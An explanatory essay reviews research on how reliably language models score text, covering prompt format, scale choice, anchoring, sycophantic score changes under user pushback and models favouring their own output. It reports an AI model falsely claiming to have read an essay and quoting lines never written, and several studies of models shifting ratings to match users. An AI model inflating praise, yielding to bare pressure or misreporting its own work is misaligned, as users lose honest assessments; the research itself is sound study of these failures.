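In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) changed the prompt in ways that more clearly keep the question the same. Their model judges scored chatbot answers to general requests, not jokes, from 1 to 5. The prompt included a rubric describing what earns each score, and the judge had to write feedback before giving its score. Some versions listed the rubric from 5 down to 1 or in random order. Others replaced the digits with letters or Roman numerals.

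In the experiment, five judges at temperature 0 scored about 5,400 answers from four datasets. The main measure was the flip rate, the percentage of scores that differed from the score under the original prompt. The table gives flip rates for the largest dataset (2,780 answers).

| Judge | Rubric from 5 to 1 | Rubric in random order | Letters A–E | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% |
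| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 30.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 26.1% | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 34.9% | 30.5% | 33.0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31.0% | 28.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% |

Most changes were small. With the reversed rubric, GPT-4o's scores moved by an average of 0.29 points across all answers, or about 1.2 points among the scores that changed. But on a five-point scale, one point can be the difference between "good" and "average".

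These percentages probably overstate the effect of the wording, because scores can change even when the same prompt is sent twice at temperature 0. Li, Dou and colleagues don't report how often that happens, but the smallest figure in each row gives a rough upper limit. Even if GPT-4o would have changed as many as 16.5% of its scores on an exact repeat, reversing the rubric added about 7 percentage points. By the same calculation, it added about 16 points for Qwen3-8B. The order of the rubric therefore had some effect on both models, and probably a larger one on the smaller model.

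The changes mostly raised some scores and lowered others. Every judge except Qwen3-8B gave each score about as often as before. Small differences in the written feedback may have shifted the scores, but the researchers did not test the causes.

GPT-4o's scores also matched human ratings about equally well with every version of the prompt. On the same dataset, the rank correlation was 0.57 with the original prompt and between 0.56 and 0.59 with the others. A user who got a 3 with one prompt and a 4 with another would have no good reason to prefer either score. Li, Dou and colleagues suggest trying unconventional formats, such as a reversed rubric or letter grades, but avoiding a random order. Their results don't fully support this advice, since the random order gave GPT-4o its highest correlation on this dataset.

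They also tried adding a reference answer, an example with a score attached, because they had found while testing a financial assistant that one example of a 4-point answer shifted the scores of unrelated answers. In the experiment, adding an example with full marks changed between 35% and 46% of scores on the largest dataset, more than most of the format changes did. The example also generally brought scores closer to human ratings, so many of the changes were probably improvements.

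A scored example changes more than the format of the question, because it shows the judge what a score is supposed to mean. But the number itself also seems to have had an effect. When the example had a score between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to give scores close to it. This is anchoring, in which a number already in the context pulls the next number toward it. If a user writes "here's a joke I'd call a 3" before asking about the scarecrow joke, a lower score could reflect the user's standard, the presence of a 3, or both.

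### Out of five, ten or a hundred

The choice of scale should make little difference to a rating, since 4 out of 5, 8 out of 10 and 80 out of 100 are the same fraction. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this with self-ratings in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered several sets of questions and then scored its answers on thirteen number ranges. Each scoring prompt asked for just a number, and only the range changed. To compare the ranges, the researchers converted every score to a scale from 0 (the bottom of its range) to 100 (the top).

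The table shows some results for 555 writing tasks. The last column gives the percentage of answers whose converted score differed by more than 10 points from their score on the 0–5 scale.

| Range in the prompt | Average converted score | Moved by more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 89.9 | – |
| 0 to 10 | 84.5 | 9.0% |
| 0 to 100 | 85.9 | 14.1% |
| −5 to 5 | 91.4 | 14.1% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 79.6 | 38.4% |
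| 0.74 to 1.48 | 79.9 | 42.7% |

Rounding could explain part of the gap between 0–5 and 0–10. Wang and colleagues assume that a model has an underlying assessment on a continuous scale, which is then rounded to one of the available scores. A story worth 92 out of 100 would get a full 5 out of 5 but only a 9 out of 10, so good work looks slightly better on the shorter scale. But when both scores are converted to a 100-point scale, rounding to whole numbers can make them differ by at most 10 points, and 9% of the answers differed by more. Some of those larger differences may be ordinary variation between runs.

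The effect was larger for tasks that required judgment, such as writing, than for mathematics, science and coding questions with checkable answers. Averaged over the twelve other ranges, about 20% of scores moved by more than 10 points on the judgment tasks, compared with 12% on the checkable ones. The tasks did not include jokes, but rating jokes is also a matter of judgment.

GPT-5-mini seems to favour familiar numbers near the top of a range, so its converted score depends partly on where those numbers fall. On an unusual scale from 6.2 to 7.2, for example, it gave a 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, although the top score was 7.2. A 7.0 on that scale converts to only 80 out of 100. On the 0–5 scale, the model gave the same answers full marks 78.9% of the time.

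Telling the model to give the maximum score to a fully correct answer helped mostly when "fully correct" had a clear meaning. On the 6.2–7.2 scale, this instruction cut the share of mathematics scores that moved by more than 10 points from 64.8% to 3.2%. For a set of open-ended requests, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%. A joke has no fully correct version, so the instruction might do little for humour.

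Translating the instructions also affected the scores. With a scoring range of 0.74 to 1.48, GPT-5-mini gave top marks to 39% of English answers when the instructions were in Japanese, 34% when they were in English, 22% in Korean and 14% in Chinese.

The scale had much less effect on how the models ranked. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score answers from eight models on six of the ranges, and the order of the models' average scores never changed. However, each average covered 500 answers, which smooths out most of the variation in individual scores. A user comparing ten jokes is relying on those individual scores, so the order of the jokes could still change with the scale.

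Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared three common scales (0–5, 0–10 and 0–100) using six models and twelve graduate students. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the same type of measure that Yagubyan used for repeated scores. Each model's scores were very similar across the three scales when it rated toxic statements (0.95 on average) and moral choices (0.96), but less so when it rated open-ended chatbot answers (0.74).

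Some or all of that drop may come from random sampling rather than the change of scale. The models ran at temperature 1, and at that setting Yagubyan's two models scored only 0.58 and 0.77 when they repeated their ratings on a single scale. The models and answers were different, but the comparison shows that random sampling alone can produce a score as low as 0.74.

Li, Zhao and colleagues found that models agreed best with people on the 0–5 scale (0.85), followed by 0–100 (0.84) and 0–10 (0.81). This isn't a strong reason to rate jokes out of five, because 0–10 did best for open-ended chatbot answers, at 0.57 compared with 0.52 for 0–5 and 0.47 for 0–100. Each of those three figures came from only 25 answers. The six male students also agreed with one another less on 0–10 than on the other two scales, which may have lowered its overall result. Agreement among the six female students hardly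 changed.

### Why so many scores are 7 or 8

Model scores cluster around a few values, often near the top of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) compared scores for preferred and rejected answers to the same requests. The preferred answers often averaged above 8 on a 1–10 scale, and the rejected ones scored only slightly lower. The paper attributes this to most answers looking strong when the judge has nothing to compare them with. When the judge rated the same answer repeatedly, about one rating in five, and often more, differed from its most common rating.

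The most common score depends on the model. In the experiment by Li, Dou and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of the answers a 5 out of 5 under the original prompt, while GPT-4o and Mistral Small most often gave a 4. A 4 from DeepSeek-V3 is therefore below its usual score, even though it looks like praise.

It also depends on what the model is judging. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) found that models scoring clinical material tended to rate the lowest cases too high and the highest too low. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 977 essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, marked from 0 to 1,000. On average, the model judges scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Some of this would happen with any judge that agreed imperfectly with the human markers, because luck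 affects which essays get the highest and lowest marks. Overall, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human marks, and the harshest averaged 189 points below.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), which had models mark Thai bar exam essays in half-point steps, found an extreme case. In one set of 15 scores, Claude Haiku 4.5 used only two values, 3.5 and 7.5, while another judge used the whole range from 4 to 10. Haiku's written justifications were coherent legal analyses, so it seems to have had trouble turning its assessments into numbers. If a chatbot scored ten jokes this way, its comments could be more informative than its scores.

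## Can a follow-up message change the score?

Suppose a chatbot gives the scarecrow joke a 7 and the user replies, "Really? I found it hilarious." If the chatbot then gives it a 9, the change may be due to random sampling. The chatbot may also have used the user's reaction as evidence that the joke deserves a higher score. Or the change may be due to sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user seems to want.

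Nobody can tell which of these happened from a single conversation. It requires comparing that conversation with others and judging how much the message should have affected the score.

### What a follow-up should be able to change

A neutral follow-up, such as "please rate the joke again", adds no information about the joke, so the second score should differ from the first only as much as scores from two new conversations differ from each other.

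"Are you sure?" also adds little information. The question makes sense after a sum, because the working may contain a mistake. A joke score has no such working to check, and anything the chatbot noticed on a second look could lower the score as easily as raise it. If the question regularly moves scores in one direction, rechecking isn't a good explanation.

A stated opinion shows how one listener reacted, and how much it should change the score depends on what the score is for. If the 7 was a prediction of how funny this user would find the joke, "I found it hilarious" is almost conclusive evidence, and the chatbot should raise the score to a 9 or 10. If the 7 was an estimate for a wide audience, the user is only one listener among many. Suppose the chatbot's average score of 7.1 deserves as much weight as the reactions of nine people (an invented number). A tenth person who would give the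 joke a 10 raises the average to (9 × 7.1 + 10) / 10 = 7.39, which justifies a rise of about 0.3 points, not two.

A reason can justify a larger change if it is true and the chatbot overlooked it at first. For example, a user might point out the second meaning of "outstanding in his field", which would matter a lot if the chatbot had missed the pun. *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (2025) describes a similar situation in a course where students appealed 185 grades and the teachers reviewed the appeals with the help of language models. The grade changed in 137 cases. Some students had received no credit for partly correct answers, so many of the changes may have been deserved, but we can't tell from the count alone whether the first marking was bad or the reviewers gave in too easily.

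### The same argument as a rebuttal and side by side

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested whether models change their answers too easily by presenting the same argument in two forms. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions on common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects, and wrote out their reasoning. Where two models disagreed, the experimenters used one model's answer and reasoning as an objection to the other's. They chose the cases so that the original answer was right about half the time, and the objection contained the right answer whenever the original was wrong.

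In one version, the user raised the objection in the next message. In the other, the model started fresh with the question and both answers, and had to pick the more accurate one. The table shows how often each model ended up with the answer from the objection. Its last two columns cover short, casual objections that gave an answer but no reasoning.

| Model | Side by side | Rebuttal with full reasoning | "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" | "The answer should be C" |
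|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 31.7% | 36.5% | 43.5% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26.5% | 36.2% | 21.6% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28.0% | 34.4% | 35.0% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.1% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 93.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.1% | 37.6% | 25.3% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.5% | 86.0% | 93.9% | 97.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.6% | 65.1% | 69.2% | 93.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53.4% | 77.9% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
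| Average | 43.6% | 56.1% | 53.8% | 84.5% |

For seven of the eight models, the same argument won more often when presented as a rebuttal than when shown side by side with another. GPT-4o mini showed the opposite pattern. The gap was large for the three Llama models and much smaller for the rest. For DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 mini, the overall difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

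Switching answers was often right, since about half of the original answers were wrong. Kim and Khashabi therefore subtracted the percentage of right answers that a model abandoned from the percentage of wrong answers that it corrected. Side-by-side judging scored highest, at 24.6 points. The follow-up "The answer should be C" scored only 17.1, because it made models give up 93% of their wrong answers and 76% of their right ones.

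Two messages with almost the same content had very different effects. When a formal message asked the model to assess "the following reasoning" but supplied only the letter of an answer, models switched answers 24% of the time. When the user casually wrote that the answer should be that letter, they switched 85% of the time. The user gave no sign of having the answer key, though "should be" could carry more authority because it is what someone with the key would write.

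Successful rebuttals also tended to be better argued than failed ones. In a sample of 319 rebuttals with full reasoning, a separate model judge scored both sides' arguments out of 25. On average, successful rebuttals scored slightly higher than the original reasoning, while failed ones scored 2.6 points lower.

When a user objects to a 7 in chat, any argument for a 9 arrives as a rebuttal, and a chatbot judges arguments less reliably that way than when it sees both sides at once. A user who wants to know whether the argument is good would do better to open a new conversation, present the cases for a 7 and a 9 together, and ask which is stronger. Kim and Khashabi give much the same advice for correcting a chatbot's answers, but they tested it only on questions with a right answer. A joke score also differs from a multiple-choice answer because it can change slightly, from 7 to 7.5, without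 reversing.

The version of their message that asked "are you sure?" also named an answer, so they didn't test that question alone. They cite an earlier experiment by Laban and colleagues, who challenged models without offering an alternative and found that accuracy always fell. If the challenge had been a useful prompt to recheck, accuracy should have held steady or improved.

### When the rebuttal is about a score

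In *When AI reviews science* (2026), a model rated research papers submitted to a conference, then received a confident, computer-generated rebuttal that contained no new evidence. Its ratings rose by 0.53 points on average, going up for 81% of the papers and down for none. Random variation would have lowered some ratings too, so it can't explain this result. The increase was about as large for papers the conference had rejected as for those it had picked for its most prestigious slots, which suggests that the higher ratings didn't come from merits the model had missed in the better papers.

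*ReviewerToo* (2025) also found that model reviewers did worse after a round of rebuttals, and names sycophancy as a possible cause. Reviewers make mistakes, so a good reviewer should sometimes change a score after reading a rebuttal. But if a reviewer's accuracy drops, it is changing the wrong scores or changing them by too much.

A user can also keep arguing over several messages. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tracked 300 conversations in which 13 models discussed contested topics with a simulated user. Over successive turns, the share of model verdicts that matched the user's view rose from 22% to 71% in one style of conversation and from 41% to 78% in the other. These verdicts were opinions rather than ratings, but if joke scores behave similarly, a user who argues for a 9 three times will get one more often than a user who argues once, even without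 saying anything new about the joke.

### Scores already in the conversation

Even if the user expresses no opinion, the chatbot's earlier score, such as a 7, may still be in the context and could pull its next score toward it. This effect is called anchoring. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. The average estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

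Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested model judges with earlier scores of this kind. The judges rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, including five pieces of creative writing. Another model had written all the texts, with instructions to make them competent but not exceptional. Each judge saw every text in three conditions: with no history, with a note that it was a revision, and with a note that also gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier score was a random number below 4, the pass mark, so it was unrelated to the text's quality, but the judge had no way of knowing that.

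For one creative text, GPT-4.1's average score was 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when the text was labelled a revision, and 4.36 when the earlier score was added to that label. Kapetanovic and colleagues picked this text because the effect was strong, so it isn't typical. Over all 20 texts, the label and earlier score together lowered GPT-4.1's scores by 0.41 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 0.71. Scores from two of the Llama models barely changed. The average drop for creative writing across all eight judges was 0.28 points, or a little over half a point on a ten-point scale.

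Small drops can matter when there is a cut-off. Claude's share of scores at or above the pass mark fell by 22 percentage points.

Scores also fell, by 0.23 points on average, when a judge had originally given a text between 3 and 4.5. This suggests that the drop didn't happen only because texts near the top of the scale have more room to fall than to rise.

It is less clear that the number itself caused the shift. In the creative example, earlier scores of 1.0 and 3.9 each raised the probability that GPT-4.1's new score would begin with a 4 from 7% to nearly 100%. This looks more like a response to being told that the text had failed before than like the wheel of fortune, where a higher number led to a higher estimate. For one summary, however, GPT-4.1's new score rose by about 0.27 points for each additional point in the earlier score. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the earlier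 score, because the note containing it also added an attempt number. The experiment also included no high earlier scores.

Telling the judge to ignore earlier scores gave mixed results. On that summary, the warning removed the link between the size of the old score and the new one, but the overall drop stayed about the same (0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the warning). Asking for step-by-step analysis increased the drop to 0.63 points. In a separate task, where GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into compliant and non-compliant, a wrong earlier label cut its accuracy by about 8 percentage points, and the warning eliminated the loss.

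The closest parallel in chat is a user who writes "another chatbot gave this joke a 3". A neutral request to rate the joke again in the same conversation is a looser parallel, because the earlier score is the chatbot's own and nobody has described it as a failure. If that earlier score does act as an anchor, repeated scores in one conversation will agree more than they should.

An earlier number may also affect the explanation. In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) had models review 98 health research papers that specialists at a UK university had already rated from 1 to 4. The models reviewed each paper once without help and once with a suggested score, which was the specialists' average, rounded. The suggestion improved accuracy, and the share of papers on which Llama-3.1-405B matched the specialists rose from 64% to 84%.

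Suggesting a score had a limited influence on the models' final scores. When Preiss and Yang suggested each of the four possible scores in turn, the final score matched the suggestion 32% of the time. A model that ignored the suggestions would have matched them 25% of the time, because one of the four would always equal the score it gave.

When a suggested score raised a rating to the specialists' level, the review also contained more about strengths and less about weaknesses than the unaided review. When it lowered a rating, the review made weaker claims of novelty. When the rating stayed wrong, the text changed much less or shifted in the opposite direction. Some agreement between the score and the text is expected, because both are parts of the same reply.

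More worryingly, the corrected reviews matched the specialists' scores but missed most of their criticisms. Preiss and Yang checked how many of the specialists' reasons for marking a paper down appeared in the reviews that had first rated it too high. The reviews covered about 24% of those reasons when the suggestion corrected the score and 20% when it didn't. These figures are rough because another model did the checking.

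A user who asks "isn't it more of a 5?" may get a reply that lowers the scarecrow joke to a 5 and calls the pun worn out. The model generated that criticism with the 5 already in the context, so it isn't independent support for the score, even though it sounds like it. Similarly, Kim and Khashabi noticed in their conversation logs that models rarely apologised for changing an answer, and instead altered or dropped their original reasoning to fit the user's.

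### Feedback on poems and essays

Research on sycophancy has included creative work almost from the start. Most later papers build on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). According to Stone and Stojnić's summary in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), that study found that many chatbots gave more positive feedback on work in which the user had a stake, and often abandoned correct answers when challenged. The usual explanation is that training makes chatbots more likely to give the kinds of replies people prefer when comparing them, and people often prefer a convincing reply that agrees with them to one that disappoints them.

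Stone and Stojnić also discuss a case in which ChatGPT praised an essay without having retrieved the text. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked the chatbot to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent, and gave it a link to one. It called the essay "a stunning piece". When she asked whether it was really reading her work, it claimed to have read every word and quoted lines she had never written.

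That case is easy because no praise could have been justified. Usually, someone has to decide how much praise the work deserves before calling the praise excessive. A 9 for a brilliant joke isn't flattery, even if the user hoped for a 9. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) starts from this idea and argues, based on psychological research on praise, that any measurement should depend on the value of what the user contributed.

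Guinzburg had written the essays, so praising them flattered her. When a chatbot rates its own scarecrow joke, a user who says "I found it hilarious" has only their own taste at stake. Agreeing with them might still please them, but it is a weaker form of flattery, so the results for users' own work may not fully apply to self-ratings.

OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in 2025 after complaints that it was too sycophantic, so companies do treat sycophancy as a fault to fix. How far they have fixed it in newer models depends partly on what should count as a fault.

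### Giving way or taking the hint?

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that much of what researchers call sycophancy comes from the useful ability to revise an answer in light of new information. On their account, the model errs by giving a user's bare assertion more weight than it deserves, not because it has a special tendency to please.

Their tests gave four recent models (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra) factual questions they could already answer correctly. Each test added a sentence supporting a wrong answer and varied its stated source. The models switched to the wrong answer far more often when the sentence cited an apparently credible source, such as a professor or a textbook, than when it gave the user's own belief. They also switched more often as the source's stated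 record of accuracy improved. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, the models that switched mostly chose the source's answer. But an unsupported claim from the user had more effect than one from another unnamed person.

Shapira and colleagues told the models in some trials that the user would see the answer and in others that only an independent grader would. The user's wrong suggestion had about the same effect either way, even though separate checks confirmed that the models could tell the two situations apart and act on the difference. This suggests that the models weren't agreeing to please whoever was reading. Training on people's preferences could still be responsible, because it could have produced a habit of agreeing that persists even when the user won't see the answer.

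The two tendencies also rise and fall together. In a comparison that included questions the models had first got wrong, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78%, which makes Opus 5 look much less sycophantic. But when a credible source made the suggestion, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, even though half of the suggestions were correct. A chatbot that keeps its score of 7 whatever the user says may therefore be resisting suggestions in general rather than judging each one well.

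They judge whether a change is justified by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be right. This may be their most useful idea for jokes, because a joke score has no right answer. "I found it hilarious" supports a small rise, and an explanation of a missed pun supports a larger one. "The score should be 9" gives almost no support for a change, although a message of that form was the most effective one in Kim and Khashabi's experiment.

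Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is weaker for creative feedback. In two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they identified the 1,000 weights (numbers a model learns in training), out of billions, that contributed most to giving way on factual questions, and set them to zero. When users pushed back on a correct answer, the rate of giving way then fell from 85% to 49% for Llama and from 38% to 15% for Qwen. The change also made both models less responsive to credible sources, which supports the claim that giving way to users and responding to credible sources share some of the same mechanism.

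Feedback on poems changed much less. On a test derived from Sharma and colleagues' work, where a lower figure means less positive critiques, Llama's figure fell from 46.4% to 42.9% and Qwen's from 42.9% to 32.1%. All the poem figures are multiples of one twenty-eighth, so the test may have included only 28 poems. If so, Llama's result changed by one poem and Qwen's by three, while setting random weights to zero also changed each model's result by one poem. Feedback on mathematics became more positive in both models, the opposite of the intended effect. Shapira and colleagues conclude that they have no consistent evidence of a shared mechanism.

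Instructions against sycophancy had equally uneven effects. One assertively worded instruction cut Qwen's figure for poems from 42.9% to 10.7% but didn't change Llama's. Even Qwen's drop isn't necessarily an improvement, because a model that rated every poem poorly would also get a low figure.

A model that has become better at defending correct facts has not necessarily become better at defending its opinion of a poem. Rating a joke is presumably more like judging a poem than answering a factual question.

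### A test for joke scores

Controlled tests of whether a follow-up message changes a chatbot's ratings of its own jokes are hard to find and may not exist. In the nearest humour research, such as *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, models rate jokes but nobody challenges their ratings afterwards. The experiment would be simple to run.

Suppose an experimenter saves 100 conversations in which a chatbot writes the scarecrow joke and scores it. The scores follow the invented probabilities used earlier for this joke. The experimenter makes three copies of each conversation and adds a different message to each copy: one neutrally repeats the request, one pushes for a higher score and one pushes for a lower score. All three messages end with the same request for a score out of ten. For comparison, the experimenter also asks for a score in 100 new conversations that contain only the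 joke. All the results below are made up.

| Second request | Average first score | Average second score | Same score both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| New conversation | 7.1 | 7.1 | 38% |
| "Please rate the joke again." | 7.1 | 7.1 | 90% |
| "I found it hilarious." | 7.1 | 7.9 | 20% |
| "It didn't make me laugh." | 7.1 | 6.0 | 10% |

The new conversations show how much scores vary without a push. With 100 scores in each row and a standard deviation of 0.7, two averages would rarely differ by more than 0.2 points by chance. Compared with the neutral repeat, the push up raised the average by 0.8 points and the push down lowered it by 1.1, so both had a real effect. In the earlier calculation, one delighted listener justified a rise of about 0.3 points, so the push up raised scores too much, at least if the score is meant for a wide audience.

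The neutral repeat separates the effect of the opinion from the effect of being asked again. In this example, asking again doesn't change the average score, but the second score matches the first 90% of the time, compared with 38% in new conversations, as we would expect if the chatbot anchored on its first score. A user who tested the chatbot by repeating the question in one chat would greatly overestimate its reliability.

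With only one conversation, a user can learn very little about whether a follow-up message changed the score. If the chatbot goes from a 7 to an 8 after "I found it hilarious", the message may have caused the change, but 30% of new conversations would have produced an 8 without it.

The experiment would need many jokes, including some bad ones. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* found that models gave favourable scores even to replies that had nothing to do with the prompt, and if most jokes start at an 8 or 9, a follow-up message can't raise the score much. It would also help to add two messages that give reasons for a higher score. A sound one could explain the double meaning of "outstanding", and an empty one could say that the joke is funny because scarecrows are made of straw. If both raised the score equally, the chatbot would be responding to the presence of a reason rather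 than its content.

Kim and Khashabi could count good and bad changes because their questions had right answers. For jokes, ratings from a panel of people could replace the right answers. The experimenter would choose some jokes that the panel rated higher than the chatbot did and some that it rated lower, then push the chatbot both to raise and to lower its score for each one. A chatbot that reconsiders the joke in response to a user's opinion should change its score more when pushed towards the panel's rating than when pushed away from it. If the score moves equally far in both directions, it depends on the push rather than the joke.

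## Does a model score its own work more generously than other work?

Suppose a chatbot scores a batch of jokes with no names attached, and its own jokes average 7.5 while a rival chatbot's average 6. The gap could come from self-preference, which means scoring one's own output higher than its quality warrants, or the chatbot's own jokes may be funnier.

A model's preference for its own work is often at least partly justified by the work's quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports experiments on tasks with known right answers. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, but much of that preference was justified because their answers were better. Unjustified preference persisted, particularly when the judge had done badly on the same task.

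A joke has no correct score, so judging whether a chatbot's 8 for its own joke is too generous requires someone or something else to rate the same joke.

### The same joke, different judges

Researchers can get a second opinion by having a different judge score the same text. In this invented example, chatbots A, B and C each write a joke, and each scores all three jokes out of ten.

| | Score from A | Score from B | Score from C |
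|---|---|---|---|
| A's joke | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| B's joke | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| C's joke | 7 | 6 | 5 |

A chatbot may score its own joke higher than others because the joke is better, so a higher score isn't enough to show bias. A gives its own joke a 9 and the other two an average of 6.5, but B and C also give A's joke their highest scores. B seems fair if we compare only the scores it gives, which are a 7 for its own joke and an average of 7 for the others.

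Comparing scores for the same joke gives a different result. B gives its own joke a 7, which is 2 points above the average score from A and C. A scores its own joke 1.5 points above the average from B and C, but it is also generous to the other jokes. It scores B's joke 2 points higher than C does and C's joke 1 point higher than B does, an average of 1.5. After we subtract that general leniency, A has no self-preference. B shows no general leniency, because it scores A's joke 1 point higher than C does and C's joke 1 point lower than A does. Its self-preference therefore stays at 2 points.

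The comparison can show that a model scores its own work differently than other judges do, but not that the model is wrong, because the other judges' scores only estimate quality. If B's joke has a second pun that affected B's score but not the other judges' scores, B's 7 could be the fairest score in its row.

### Evidence that models favour their own work

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores models gave their own medical answers with the scores they gave other models' answers. Eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then scored all eight answers to each question on five criteria, from 0 to 5, and ranked the answers from best to worst. The models saw the answers in random order, without names.

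Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven judges did, by an average of 1.22 places in a list of eight. The table also compares each model's scores for its own answers with the other judges' scores, and shows what share of rival answers each model ranked below its own.

| Judge | Places higher than other judges | Score compared with other judges | Rivals ranked below its own answer |
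|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

The last column is a poor guide to bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above almost all of its rivals', but the eight judges together also put them first 69% of the time. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answers below most of its rivals', but the other judges ranked them even lower.

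The scores are also hard to interpret on their own. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but ranked them more than two places higher. This would happen if Terra scored everything harshly. It would give its own work a low score if a user asked for a number, but would usually choose that work over a rival's if asked to pick between them. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored its own answers 0.67 points higher than the other judges did, equivalent to about 1.3 points on a ten-point scale.

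Rankings avoid the problem of harsh and lenient judges, but they add a small distortion because a judge that moves its own answer up has to move others down. In the invented example, C ranks its own joke half a place higher than A and B do on average, but only because B ranks its own joke above C's. If this effect were spread evenly over the medical answers, a judge with no self-preference would show a difference of nearly 0.2 places, which is about half of the smallest figure in the table but a small fraction of the largest.

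Ansari and colleagues have not yet finished comparing the rankings with doctors' judgments, so the judges may have been right about some of their own answers. The effect averaged 1.26 places without the five criteria, almost the same as with them. The effect was about half as large when the models ranked simulated consultations with patients instead of single answers.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether objective criteria would remove the bias. Twelve judge models answered yes-or-no questions that a program could also check, such as whether code passed a particular test or whether a reply avoided commas. Among the checks that outputs had failed, the researchers counted how often each judge wrongly recorded a pass. They then divided the judge's error rate on its own output by its error rate on unrelated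 models' output. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

On the programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.83 for Qwen 3 235B to 20.15 for GPT-5, and most were clearly above 1. GPT-5 was about twenty times as likely to overlook a failure in its own code as in code from an unrelated model, though 97% of its verdicts were correct. The effect was much weaker for simple instructions such as avoiding commas. Eleven of the twelve ratios for these instructions were above 1, but Pombal and colleagues count only two of them as statistically significant.

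They also tested medical conversations with more subjective criteria, using a majority vote of five models in place of a right answer. Self-preference shifted some models' overall results by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 overestimated its own result by about 4. Yet five of the twelve judges had ratios below 1, meaning they were stricter with their own output than with others'. Judges were more prone to self-preference on criteria about communication than on criteria about accuracy. This is a bad sign for ratings of jokes, which depend almost entirely on communication and taste.

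A chatbot may favour its own work less when it scores that work alone than when it compares it with other work. On the simple instructions, Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when a judge chose between two outputs than when it assessed one at a time. A chatbot that rates its own scarecrow joke fairly might still favour it over another chatbot's joke.

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied only choices between two answers. They compared how often a model preferred its own answer with how often a panel of three other models preferred it. By this measure, Qwen2.5-72B slightly undervalued its own answers when they were paired with Llama 3.1 70B's. Qwen chose its own 52.3% of the time, while the panel chose Qwen's 54.5% of the time. Without the panel, Qwen would have seemed biased toward its own answers, because Llama chose them only 50.0% of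 the time.

Small models favored their own answers much more strongly. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion weights, chose its own answers 41.7 percentage points more often than the panel did, compared with 2.1 points for the version with 14 billion. The panel agreed with human raters on 74 of the 100 pairs of answers that Chen and colleagues checked.

None of these three studies focused on creative writing. The first two mostly covered medicine, code and simple instructions, and the third used general requests, translations and factual questions.

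### Evidence that the effect is small or runs both ways

A small model that judges answers may pick its own bad answer over a better one because it can't tell that its answer is bad. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. A judge that really prefers its own work should pick its own bad answer more often than the other model's.

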